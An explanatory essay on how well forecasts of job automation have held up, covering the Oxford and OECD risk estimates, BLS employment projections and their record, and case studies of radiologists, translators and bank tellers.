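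There is evidence that people in the same line of work do different tasks, at least in different countries. When Quintini compared other countries with Canada, about 70% of the difference in automation risk came from people in the same industry doing different tasks, and only 30% from countries having different mixes of industries. When she compared occupations instead, tasks and the mix of occupations mattered equally. But a difference between Slovak and Canadian machine operators doesn't prove that operators within Canada work differently from one another.

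Not all the evidence for low estimates depends on the Oxford labels. A German study by Dengler and Matthes, cited by Arntz and colleagues, computed the share of routine tasks in each occupation and found 15% of jobs at high risk. According to Epoch AI, a 2019 study by Duckworth and colleagues collected new task ratings from 156 experts and also found few occupations that machines could take over entirely. These studies support the lower figures better than the agreement between 9% and 14% does, since both of those estimates use the same 70 judgements.

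When a machine can handle most versions of a job but not all of them, Osborne and Frey expect firms to simplify the work until the machine can do it. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted tractors. If Osborne and Frey are right, the task-based method counts too few people as high-risk. In the example of 100 workers, suppose machines can do 30% of the work of each of the 80 people below the cut-off. That adds up to 24 full-time jobs, although none of the 80 counts as high-risk. Whether the firm cuts those 24 jobs depends on whether it can reorganise the work, and on how much more customers buy if the price falls.

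Arntz and colleagues expect workers to adjust as well, by moving to tasks that the machine doesn't do. They cite research on German metalworkers after computer-controlled cutting machines became part of apprenticeship training. Workers who had qualified before the change were worse off only if they later switched occupation. Those who stayed seem to have learned the new machines on the job. The finding concerns one technology in a country with unusually strong apprenticeships, so it shows that workers can adjust this way but not how often they do.

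Osborne and Frey also point out that more than 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 and fewer than 2% are now, so they find 47% unremarkable and the two lower estimates "extremely low". They are right that machines can transform a very large share of jobs. But agriculture took about a century to shrink that much, and their 2013 paper suggested a decade or two for the 47%.

### Disagreements about method

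No survey of workplaces can settle the rest of the dispute, which is about how to turn expert opinions into a percentage.

Arntz and colleagues' 9%, the first estimate for individual workers, was based on gender, education, income, industry and firm size as well as tasks. Osborne and Frey point out that this has strange consequences. An accountant becomes less automatable if he earns more, and a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi becomes safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven one for decades. One could defend these variables as stand-ins for tasks the survey missed, since a better-paid accountant probably does harder work, but then the 9% partly reflects who does the job as well as what it involves. Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimate of 14% left out demographic variables, which Osborne and Frey suggest may be why it is higher.

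The choice of statistical model matters even more. Suppose 100 workers report exactly the same tasks, but 60 are in occupations that scored 0.95 in 2013 and 40 are in occupations that scored 0.05. A model that uses only tasks as inputs gives all 100 the average score, 0.59. The average risk has not changed, but the number of high-risk workers has fallen from 60 to zero. Some of the fall from 47% to 9% could therefore come from averaging, even if the workers within each occupation are all alike.

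In *The Future of Employment Revisited*, Stephany and Lorenz (2021) used new data to test how much the choice of model matters. In the winter of 2017–18 they asked 35 experts from Austrian companies and from machine learning whether technology would replace a significant part of the typical tasks in each of Austria's 100 most common occupations within ten years. They linked the answers to the tasks of individual German workers in the OECD survey and predicted scores for about 4,400 people in Austria and Germany.

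They did this with two models. One used only the 45 occupations on which at least three quarters of the experts agreed, and treated each as a yes or no. The other was a fractional model, which accepts any value between 0 and 1, so they entered accountants as 0.63 because 63% of the experts had said yes. The yes/no model produced many scores near 0 or 1 and a large high-risk group. The fractional model, the type that Arntz and colleagues used, produced scores bunched in the middle and few high-risk workers. Both models ranked the broad occupational groups in almost the same order, with clerical workers at the top and professionals near the bottom.

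Stephany and Lorenz conclude that the choice of model explains most of the gap between the published estimates, rather than variety within occupations. Both versions in their test used the tasks of individual workers, so the test shows that the choice of model can produce a large gap on its own. It doesn't show that variety has no effect, because they never compared either version with one that ignored it. A yes/no model also doesn't always give a high figure. Nedelkoska and Quintini started from yes/no labels too and got 14%, so it matters how well the survey questions separate the two groups of occupations.

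The yes/no approach is also weak because its models are trained only on clear cases. Stephany and Lorenz excluded the 55 occupations on which the experts disagreed from their training data, and Frey and Osborne labelled only the 70 occupations they felt most sure about. Such models will tend to rate other occupations as clear cases too, which may explain why the high-risk group is so large.

Osborne and Frey argue that accuracy should decide between the models, and that their non-linear model's confident scores are justified because it predicted hidden labels better than the OECD study's linear model. But the measure they used depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all 702 scores would not change it, yet no occupation would be above the 0.7 cut-off and the 47% would become 0%. The test is evidence that their model reproduces the experts' ranking better, but it cannot show how many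 jobs belong above the cut-off.

The cut-off also makes the estimates of 14% and 47% look further apart than they are. Osborne and Frey note that the median job in the 2018 study has a 48% risk. If both studies had used a cut-off of 50%, the share of jobs above it would have been 46% in the OECD study and 64% using the 2013 scores. These figures cover different countries, but the smaller gap would have caused much less argument.

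### Whether task scores predicted employment better

In 2021 the OECD examined what had happened to the jobs that Nedelkoska and Quintini had scored. A working paper by Georgieff and Milanez and a short brief, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), report the results for 38 broad occupational groups in 21 countries from 2012, when most of the survey took place, to 2019.

| Occupations, 2012 to 2019 | Average employment growth |
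|---|---|
| Riskier half | 6% |
| Safer half | 18% |
| All 38 groups | 12% |

These averages count every occupational group equally. Weighting the groups by size gives average growth in total employment of 8.4%, ranging from 3.3% in Finland to 23.5% in Ireland. Part of that growth was recovery from the financial crisis.

Riskier groups grew more slowly, so the scores pass the rank test. Some of these groups shrank, including metal and machinery workers and handicraft and printing workers. Employment fell most, by 13.5%, among clerical support workers outside general office and record-keeping jobs. Jobs in riskier groups also became slightly less stable. For every ten percentage points of extra risk, the time people had spent with their employer fell by about a month over the seven years, after allowing for age.

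The OECD calls its estimates "good predictors" of employment growth, which is too generous. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs above the cut-off, but their employment grew faster than that of any other group except computing professionals. Assemblers had the third-highest risk, and their employment also grew faster than average. The brief says that all the shrinking groups were at high risk, but its ranking puts one of them, sales workers, just below the average. It also doesn't compare the results with earlier trends, so some of the gap between 6% and 18% may have existed before 2012.

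Countries with more jobs at high risk of automation in 2012 did not have slower job growth afterwards, even after the researchers allowed for differences in wealth, taxes and labour market policy. These countries also tended to have faster productivity growth, and countries that added more robots did not create fewer jobs. This fits a demand response, although the OECD describes the evidence on productivity and robots as only suggestive.

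In 2012, 74% of less-educated workers were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. Over the next seven years, less-educated workers became more concentrated in the riskiest jobs. Their employment rate did not fall behind that of other groups, mainly because fewer people in the population had little education. This was partly because young people stayed in education longer, not because the risky jobs turned out to be safe.

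These results and the tests of the 2013 scores differ too much to show which forecasts predicted employment better. The OECD gap looks larger than the one Coelli and Borland found in the United States, but it covers other countries, a longer period and much broader occupational groups, and it does not account for the groups' sizes.

The OECD's test also could not show whether scoring individual workers helped. To compare risk with employment statistics, the researchers averaged workers' scores within each occupational group. This turned the task-based estimate back into one score per occupation, and Stephany and Lorenz found that the ranking of occupations hardly depends on the method. The task-based approach differs in claiming that, of two people with the same job title, the one with more automatable tasks is at greater risk. Testing that claim would require following the same people for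 years after they reported their tasks, but the OECD compared only occupational groups.

Epoch AI reports that the scores from Arntz and colleagues, like other broad measures of automation, are associated with weaker hiring across the economy. Measures focused only on AI showed no such link in the same kind of comparison. The broad scores probably pick up the effects of older technology, such as industrial robots and office software, which is a reason for caution in using them to rank jobs by exposure to AI.

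### Most change happened inside occupations

Both kinds of estimate use the tasks in today's jobs to draw conclusions about future jobs. This assumes that those tasks will stay roughly the same, or at least that they can be used to predict which occupations will shrink. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, tested this for the United States between 2005 and 2015, using O*NET surveys of workers in 371 occupations that made up about 60% of all jobs.

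The work people do in a country can change because workers in the same occupations start doing different tasks, or because employment shifts towards occupations with different tasks. Freeman and colleagues separated these two effects with a standard calculation. For each occupation, they multiplied its initial share of employment by the change in its tasks to get the within-occupation part, and the initial level of the task by the change in the occupation's share of employment to get the between-occupation part. They then added up each part across all occupations. A small remainder covers cases where both changed at once.

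| Share of workers reporting | 2005 | 2015 | Change (points) | Within occupations | Between occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A highly automated job | 17.4% | 14.3% | −3.1 | −2.9 | −0.6 |
| Much repetitive motion | 47.9% | 48.7% | +0.8 | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| Much freedom to make decisions | 71.5% | 66.8% | −4.7 | −4.5 | +0.5 |
| Much work in a group or team | 74.2% | 79.8% | +5.6 | +5.3 | +0.7 |

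Work became more repetitive overall, for example, even though employment shifted slightly away from repetitive occupations, as automation forecasts would suggest. The shift was outweighed by work becoming more repetitive within occupations. Changes within occupations were larger than the effect of employment shifting between them for all 17 characteristics in the paper's main analysis and for 222 of the 244 survey questions checked. The paper also cites a European study covering 1995 to 2015 that found the same pattern for seven out of eight characteristics.

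The drop in highly automated jobs is surprising after a decade of better software and robots, and part of it may not be real. Epoch AI cites research suggesting that workers' standards shift, so they stop calling a process automated once they are used to it. The answers also come from 20 to 40 workers per occupation, so they measure small changes fairly roughly.

The more damaging result for forecasters is that an occupation's level of automation in 2005 explained less than 1% of the variation in how its share of employment changed over the next ten years. Repetitiveness explained even less, and no single characteristic in the surveys explained more than 4%. Combining many characteristics, as the Oxford and OECD models try to do, would explain more, but Freeman and colleagues don't expect task data alone to explain much. Employment also depends on which industries are growing, on wages and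 on how customers respond to prices.

Their data end in 2015, before generative AI, and cover a decade in which most of the changes were modest. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that most recent studies of AI and jobs still focus on tasks, including studies that score what language models can do.

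## The US government's ten-year employment projections

Every year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment in about 800 occupations ten years ahead. Unlike the Oxford and OECD estimates, these projections include an amount and a date, so both the rank test and the size test apply.

These are also the projections teenagers are most likely to see at school. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), high school students, parents, teachers and career counsellors use them to see which jobs are in demand. They appear in the Occupational Outlook Handbook, the government's free online careers guide, whose profiles cover about four out of five American jobs. State agencies build their own projections from the national ones, and policymakers use both to decide which training courses to fund.

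### From the whole economy to one occupation

BLS first projects the population, the share of people in the labour force, and GDP. It then projects how much consumers will buy from each industry and how much the country will import and export, and uses these to estimate each industry's output. Finally, it combines that output with an estimate of the labour needed per unit to project the number of workers in the industry.

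To get from industries to occupations, BLS uses the National Employment Matrix, a table of the share of each industry's workers in each occupation. In 2019, for example, flight attendants made up 25.8% of workers in scheduled air transport, pilots and flight engineers 16.1%, and ticket agents 13.9%. These figures come from *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay 2020), a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

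Finally, analysts change these shares where they expect an industry to need more or fewer workers in a given occupation. Suppose the airlines employ 400,000 people, 55,600 of them ticket agents, and BLS expects the industry to grow by 10%. If the agents' share stays the same, their number rises to about 61,200. If analysts cut the share by a fifth because passengers book online, the number falls by 12% to about 48,900, even though the industry grows.

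The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a list of these adjustments, giving the direction and reason for each but not the size. For 2024–34, analysts lowered the share of claims adjusters in every industry because they expect software and AI to automate much of the work. They raised the share of personal financial advisers in investment firms because an ageing population wants more advice, but noted that automated "robo-advisers" would partly offset this.

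The method also assumes full employment in the final year, so projected total employment follows from the projected size of the labour force. The projections therefore cannot show mass unemployment, whatever happens to technology. If BLS projects 3% growth in total employment, a student can learn almost nothing from that about whether AI will leave people without work. The projections are more informative about which occupations will grow or shrink relative to others.

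### Twenty-seven occupations that were supposed to shrink

Handel's 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics is the best check on how these projections handle automation. It covers 27 occupations that widely cited works on robots and AI had used as examples of vulnerable jobs. These occupations accounted for about 31 million jobs in 2008, a fifth of the total. Earlier computers had little effect on ten of them, including truck drivers, fast food workers and cleaners. The other 17, including programmers, cashiers and ticket agents, had already been exposed to office software, the internet or offshoring.

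| Change in jobs, 2008–18 | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 10 occupations little affected by earlier computing | +8.7% | +13.9% |
| 17 occupations already affected by it | +7.1% | +2.7% |
| All of these occupations | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All US jobs | +10.1% | +6.6% |

(Public relations specialists are missing from the 2008–18 figures for lack of data.)

BLS correctly projected that the jobs writers had named as the first to go would not shrink. But the close match between 7.8% and 7.5% was due in good part to luck. BLS projected about 690,000 too few jobs for the first group and about 790,000 too many for the second, so the errors nearly cancelled. The recession and its aftermath also held total job growth well below the projection. BLS had expected the vulnerable occupations to grow more slowly than the economy, but they grew slightly faster.

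For single occupations, the projections were often far off.

| Occupation | Change 1999–2009 | Projected 2008–18 | Actual 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −35.9% | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Journalists | −19.6% | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Surgeons | −8.0% | +17.0% | −30.0% |
| Freight and stock movers | +4.9% | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Customer service representatives | +22.7% | +17.7% | +32.0% |
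| Personal financial advisers | +86.9% | +30.1% | +30.4% |

Across the 26 occupations with figures, the projections missed by an average of about 15 percentage points, with some too high and others too low. Online shopping probably created many of the extra warehouse jobs, while websites took over much of the ticket agents' work. Handel doubts that robots had much to do with the fall in the number of surgeons.

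A much cruder method is to assume that each occupation will keep growing or shrinking as it did in 1999–2009. Handel's figures allow a rough comparison of this method with the official projections for 24 occupations, though the earlier data leave out the self-employed. The old trend came closer for 11 of them, including programmers, ticket agents, journalists and customer service representatives. BLS came closer for the other 13 and avoided some very large errors that the trend would have produced, such as another 87% growth in the number of financial advisers. Its analysts therefore improved somewhat on the old trend, but for occupations already in steep decline they were too quick to assume that the decline was nearly over.

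### Where the programmers went

Some of the error for programmers may come from job titles. BLS counts programmers, who mainly write and test code from a given design, separately from the people who design software. Including the neighbouring occupations in Handel's tables changes the result.

| Thousands of US jobs | 2008 | 2018 projected | 2018 actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 426.7 | 414.4 | 250.3 |
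| Software engineers, applications | 514.8 | 689.9 | 944.2 |
| Software engineers, systems software | 394.8 | 515.0 | 421.3 |
| All three | 1,336.3 | 1,619.3 | 1,615.8 |

BLS projected 21.2% growth for the three software occupations combined, and they grew by 20.9%, but its projection of how those workers would be split among job titles was badly wrong.

Movement between job titles could therefore account for as much as the entire forecast error for programmers. Some of that movement may be relabelling, where the same person does the same work under a new code, but some is a real change in hiring, since Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) analysts say that workers in other computer occupations increasingly do programming tasks. Offshoring also played a part, and BLS considers it the main reason for the decline it projected for 2019–29. The totals don't show how much each cause contributed. Handel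 left occupations out of his list of the biggest losers when he believed that coding changes explained their decline, but he kept programmers in.

For ticket agents, freight movers and customer service representatives, his tables list no similar occupation that the missing jobs could have moved to or come from. Changes to the classification may also have affected some of these numbers, but websites and online shopping are more plausible explanations for the ticket agent and freight mover figures.

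A teenager who read in 2008 that the number of programming jobs would barely change, and who learned to build software anyway, would have done well. The Handbook's projection for the narrow occupation of programmer was a poor guide to the prospects of people with programming skills.

### How often occupations collapse

Projections for single occupations miss so often that it helps to know how occupations usually change. Handel found that most people worked in occupations that changed slowly between 1999 and 2018. About half of all jobs were in occupations that grew or shrank by no more than 10% per decade, and 83% were in occupations that changed by no more than 30%. The 15% of occupations that shrank by a quarter or more per decade held only 9% of the jobs. Only 21 occupations, with 1% of the jobs, halved in a decade.

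Sharp declines were more common in small occupations. Among occupations with fewer than 50,000 jobs in 1999, about 13% of jobs were in ones that shrank by a quarter or more per decade, compared with about 5% among occupations with more than 250,000 jobs. A forecast that a very large occupation will collapse within ten years therefore needs stronger evidence than the same forecast for a small one.

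Most of the occupations that collapsed lost jobs to technologies that had been around for a long time. Between 1999 and 2018, the number of telephone operators fell by 90%, word processors and typists by 80%, and data entry keyers by 66%. The number of sewing machine operators also fell by 66%, and trade as well as machinery probably contributed. Occupations that lost more than 5% of their jobs lost 8.5 million in total, or 7.4% of all jobs in 1999, while other occupations gained about 28 million.

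### Are the projections too slow to notice technology?

Frey and Osborne argued that the BLS projections lag behind technology. The projections seem open to this objection because BLS assumes that past relationships will continue and makes adjustments only when the evidence is strong.

Atalay provides the best test of the projections. He compared those made in 2010 with how each occupation's share of the workforce changed up to 2019. They accounted for 25.6% of the variation between occupations, and an earlier set for 2000–10 accounted for 16.3%. Frey and Osborne's scores alone accounted for 18.5% of the variation in 2010–19. That is far more than the 2.4% Coelli and Borland found, probably in part because Atalay used broader occupational groups, in which fluctuations in small occupations average out.

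Atalay then tested whether the scores explained anything the projections had missed. They accounted for a further 8.3% of the variation, so the two together explained about a third. If BLS had already taken full account of automation, the scores should have added nothing. He measured this on the same decade he used to fit the relationship, so a new decade would be a harder test.

BLS's own example of a successful adjustment, in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025), also supports the objection. In the early 2000s, before employment data showed any fall in photographic process workers, BLS analysts anticipated the effect of digital cameras and projected a decline of 23.6% from 2004 to 2014. They got the direction right but badly underestimated the decline, which was two-thirds, from 86,300 jobs to 28,800.

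In the 2010s, government analysts left the effect of self-driving trucks out of their projections because they considered it too uncertain. Their caution was justified, as the number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

In Handel's comparison, BLS was too pessimistic about employment in the occupations that writers expected AI and robots to hit for the first time. Its worst overestimates were mainly in occupations that older technology or offshoring was already shrinking, such as programmers, ticket agents and telemarketers. This fits Coelli and Borland's finding that the Oxford scores mostly captured the decline of clerical work. On this record, BLS was slow to recognize how long existing declines would last. There is little sign that it missed a new wave of job losses from AI before 2018, though this doesn't show whether it is missing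 one now.

### How BLS treats AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) treats AI like any other technology, so its analysts change an occupation's projection only when they see convincing evidence about the direction and size of AI's effect. BLS staff used published AI exposure scores to decide which occupations to study. Machovec and colleagues then explained the reasoning for several occupations, using what analysts knew in June 2024.

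In their case study of software developers, the analysts considered how AI could affect both productivity and demand. AI is well suited to writing, testing and documenting code, so each developer can produce more. But cheaper software may sell in larger quantities, and companies also need developers to build and maintain AI systems. The analysts found no clear evidence that productivity would grow faster than demand, and they projected that employment of software developers would grow 17.9% between 2023 and 2033, compared with 4.0% for all occupations. The projection depends on how strongly software sales respond to price, but they gave no estimate of this.

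In the legal case study, BLS projected growth of 5.2% for lawyers and 1.2% for paralegals. Language models can search and summarise documents, work that takes up much of a paralegal's time. They save lawyers time too, but clients want to talk to a lawyer, and somebody has to check the output for errors. The argument about checking rests partly on mistakes that models made in 2023 and 2024. Models have improved a great deal since, so the lawyers' advantage now depends more on clients' preferences and on who is responsible when something goes wrong.

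Bureau of Labor Statistics analysts have since widened their research from language models to include image and video generation and AI agents, according to the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. Most of the expected changes are in computing, the arts and media, business administration, sales, office work and law.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) still assumes that productivity will grow as it has in the past. According to BLS, if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the projected number of jobs would stay the same, because the method would turn the whole gain into extra output. The method could account for AI raising productivity more in some industries than in others, but BLS has no data on which industries those would be. BLS also warns that if technology advances much faster than it has historically, its methods "are unlikely to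 yield reasonable results".

### The projections for 2024 to 2034

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that total employment will grow by 3.1% between 2024 and 2034, from 170.0 million to 175.2 million jobs. It grew by 13.0% in the previous decade. Most of the slowdown comes from an ageing population, not from AI. Ageing also creates jobs, and BLS expects home health and personal care aides to account for about one in seven of the added jobs.

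Among the 22 broad groups, BLS expects healthcare support to grow fastest, by 12.4%, followed by computer and mathematical occupations at 10.1%. It expects office and administrative support to shrink most, by 3.9% or about 762,000 jobs, and sales occupations to shrink by 2.0%.

For occupations that analysts expect AI to affect, the projected effects are small and changed little from the previous year's projections, except for personal financial advisers.

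| Occupation | Projected 2023–33 | Projected 2024–34 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −5.0% | −5.5% |
| Claims adjusters | −4.4% | −5.1% |
| Medical transcriptionists | −4.7% | −4.9% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% | +0.2% |
| Personal financial advisers | +17.1% | +9.6% |
| All occupations | +4.0% | +3.1% |

In one year, BLS nearly halved its projected growth for financial advisers, although it argued both times that older clients with complicated finances prefer a person. A student who chose the job because of the 17% growth projection would have seen it revised before finishing the first year of a degree.

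The projections also span a much narrower range than past outcomes. Among the occupations that BLS lists as affected by AI, procurement clerks have the steepest projected fall, at 8.7%, and only 64 of all 832 occupations (under 8%) have a steeper one. Between 1999 and 2018, 28% of occupations shrank by 10% or more per decade. A careful forecaster will stay close to the average, because nobody can tell in advance which occupations will shrink sharply. But anyone who reads −5% as the worst likely outcome for customer service work will be misled. BLS advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of the changes instead of the exact values, which amounts to using the projections to rank occupations.

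BLS replaced this set in August 2026 with projections for 2025–35. It now projects slightly higher total growth, at 3.5%, and again expects office work to lose about 750,000 jobs. Projected growth in computer and mathematical occupations fell from 10.1% to 7.3%, which is still twice the average.

Alongside the new projections, BLS began to sort occupations into four bands of AI exposure, from low to very high. TechInformed, a technology news site, counts 206 occupations in the top band, including customer service representatives, whose employment BLS expects to fall 5% by 2035, and web developers, whose employment it expects to grow nearly 4%. The bands only compare occupations with one another, and like other exposure scores, they don't distinguish between AI helping workers and AI replacing them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*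 (2026), the theoretical sources behind the bands also assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, so the label a student finds today is partly based on what AI could do three years ago.

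## Predictions about radiologists, translators and bank tellers

Teenagers usually ask about one occupation rather than a percentage of all jobs. For radiologists, translators and bank tellers, we can compare a prediction with what happened and trace the reasons. But three chosen cases cannot show how often such predictions fail. Radiologists and bank tellers became famous examples largely because their jobs survived, and telemarketers and telephone operators would give the opposite impression. Handel's comparison of 27 occupations is a better guide to the overall record.

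### Radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do a better job than them within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

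Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than people. His advice would be good only if hospitals also wanted fewer radiologists by the time new trainees qualified.

Radiologists take a long time to qualify. A doctor who wrote about Hinton's prediction in The New Republic was in the third year of college in 2016 and still in the second year of specialist training in 2024. An American who was 16 in 2016 and went straight through college, medical school and five or six years of specialist training would qualify in about 2031, after even the ten-year version of the forecast had ended.

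So far the advice looks bad. The number of radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over ten years, according to an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. The American College of Radiology, a professional body, reports growth of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, and about a fifth of the adverts were more than 60 days old. In 2026 hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology, 31 more than the year before, according to *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026), a Synthesis Health blog post. The share of places filled fell from 98.4% to 97.6%.

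Some of these figures are weaker evidence of demand than they seem. The share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, which adds to the vacancies. RT Medical describes an analysis of 20,800 job adverts in which many of the unfilled jobs were in places where radiologists don't want to live. The number of training places also limits how many radiologists there can be, so weaker demand would probably reduce vacancies before it reduced the number of radiologists.

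Radiologists' share of US physicians fell from 4.55% in 2010 to 4.35% in 2016 and 4.26% in 2019, according to American Medical Association counts in Handel's article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But the decline began before Hinton's prediction, and the number of radiologists kept rising.

### Why hospitals still need radiologists

The software improved, but more slowly than Hinton expected, and it took over only parts of the work. The 2025 Works in Progress article *AI isn't replacing radiologists* counts more than 700 radiology models cleared by US regulators. Most detect a single problem in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest CT. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a model is used on images from a hospital it wasn't trained on. In 2024, only about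 48% of radiologists used AI.

This obstacle is shrinking. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and put urgent scans first in the queue, and some that draft a preliminary reading.

Regulation is also an obstacle. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Regulators demand much more evidence for software that works without a doctor, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Better models won't remove these rules by themselves. But the rules let one doctor sign off many more scans with AI's help, so they protect the occupation better than they protect the number of jobs.

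A 2012 study in three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on things like supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. A reader commenting on the Works in Progress article pointed out that the total includes time spent on meals and on hands-on procedures that many radiologists don't do. The share would be higher for someone who mainly reads scans.

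Demand has grown too. The best evidence that faster reading leads to more scans comes from the early 2000s, before modern AI, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists became 27% more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Results came back faster, and doctors ordered more scans. The number of scans per insured American rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, while the American Medical Association's count of radiologists rose 17%.

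It is less clear that AI itself has had this effect. Radiologists' caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of this to AI tools that made imaging cheaper and faster. But an ageing population and wider insurance coverage would have raised demand anyway, and fewer than half of radiologists were using AI in 2024. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that the tools are not yet easing workloads. The simplest explanation for the failed forecast is that software had not taken over reading scans by 2021, or even by 2026.

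Hinton puts more weight on demand. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, a June 2026 podcast interview, he called his forecast a bad prediction because cheaper scans lead to more scans and because he had misunderstood the job. He had based his idea of it on a former student who became a radiologist, only read scans and never talked to people. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually and says he was "way early", but he said he didn't know whether there will be more or fewer radiologists.

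He now applies the same reasoning to call centres and reaches the opposite conclusion. People won't call much more often about their bills just because calls are cheaper to answer, so he expects AI to replace call centre workers. His interviewer replied that companies using AI for simple questions let their staff spend longer on the harder ones. This forecast will be easier to check than the one about radiologists, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts customer service representatives every year.

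Hinton's warning could also have put students off related jobs that are in demand. Radiologic technologists, for example, operate the scanners and don't need a bachelor's degree. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones (2026) puts their median pay in the San Francisco Bay Area at about $142,000 and estimates that the region is 600 short. Jones runs training programmes at a large local hospital system, so he has an interest in recruiting students. He also warns that AI may be taking over the routine work that beginners used to learn from.

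### Translators and interpreters

Translators and interpreters are among Handel's 27 occupations. BLS expected their number to grow by 22.2% between 2008 and 2018, but it grew by 49.4%. Handel says globalisation drove the growth that BLS expected to continue, because more businesses needed translations. Machine translation improved greatly in those years, but anyone who expected it to shrink the occupation by 2018 was wrong.

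Later projections have been less accurate, erring in the opposite direction. *US predicts strong job growth*, from the language-industry news site Slator, gives the projection for 2016–26, and O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends* gives the national figures for 2024.

| BLS projection | Jobs at the start | Projected jobs | Actual jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 50,900 | 62,200 | 76,100 in 2018 |
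| 2016–26 | 68,200 | 80,300 | 75,300 in 2024 |
| 2019–29 | 77,400 | 92,900 | 75,300 in 2024 |
| 2024–34 | 75,300 | 76,600 | not yet known |

If the growth projected in 2019 had been steady, the occupation would have had about 85,000 jobs in 2024, nearly 10,000 more than it did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects growth of 2% between 2025 and 2035. A student who read the 2019 projection at 16 would have seen a fast-growing occupation, but it had stopped growing by the time she finished university.

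National totals cannot show how many translator jobs there would have been without machine translation. Carl Benedikt Frey, co-author of the 47% estimate, and Pedro Llanos-Paredes tried to work this out in *Lost in Translation* (2025) by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States. They found that translator employment grew more slowly where Google Translate use rose more. Each extra percentage point of use was associated with about 0.7 percentage points less growth. They estimate that the country would otherwise have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

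That is a large number for an occupation with 78,300 jobs in 2023. If it is right, machine translation was already taking work from translators in the years when their number grew fastest, and growing demand hid the loss. But the comparison is observational, so places that adopted Google Translate quickly may have differed in other ways that affected translators.

Evidence from freelance websites points the same way. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study in which routine translation jobs fell by 13% to 20% after Google Translate added a language pair. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023) found that after the release of ChatGPT, freelance translators took 9.0% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less from them, relative to similar freelancers in construction design. Since earnings fell by much more than the number of jobs, the remaining jobs were probably smaller or worse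 paid. These are early results from one platform, and language models have improved a lot since.

Official pay figures look better, but they leave out self-employed workers, who are the most likely to have lost income. Slator notes that about 32% of translators and interpreters were self-employed in 2023. Median pay for those in employment rose 0.4%, less than inflation, from $59,940 in 2024 to $60,170 in May 2025. BLS also counts interpreters, who work with speech, together with translators, who work with text, so a steady total could hide a fall in one group and growth in the other.

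Translators increasingly correct machine drafts instead of translating from scratch, which the industry calls post-editing. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) reports that translators tend to dislike post-editing, mainly because of how companies organise it. It describes platforms that break texts into fragments, pay little and give translators no say in the arrangement. It also finds that technology-related employment in the language industry looks healthy.

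The forecast that machines would learn to translate was right. Demand kept the number of translators' jobs rising for about a decade, and then growth stopped. Regulation protected translators less than it protected radiologists, because most businesses can use a machine translation without a qualified person's approval.

### Bank tellers

Bank tellers did not disappear after banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s, although that was the natural prediction because the machines do much of what tellers used to do. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), Bessen explains why tellers remained. The machines cut the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened more of them, increasing the number of urban branches by 43%.

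A city with 100 branches and 20 tellers in each would have 2,000 tellers. With 143 branches and 13 tellers in each, it would have 1,859, so the new branches would have made up for most of the jobs lost to the machines, but not quite all. Growth elsewhere, including in places that had few branches before, helped keep the national total from falling.

Tellers also had less cash to count, so they spent more time dealing with customers and selling products such as credit cards and loans, work that ATMs could not do.

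Deregulation, as well as cheaper branches, contributed to the expansion. American states had long restricted where banks could open branches, but they relaxed these rules during the 1980s, and in 1994 Congress allowed banks to branch across state lines. Some of the new branches would probably have opened without cash machines, so the case is weaker evidence for the demand response than people often suggest.

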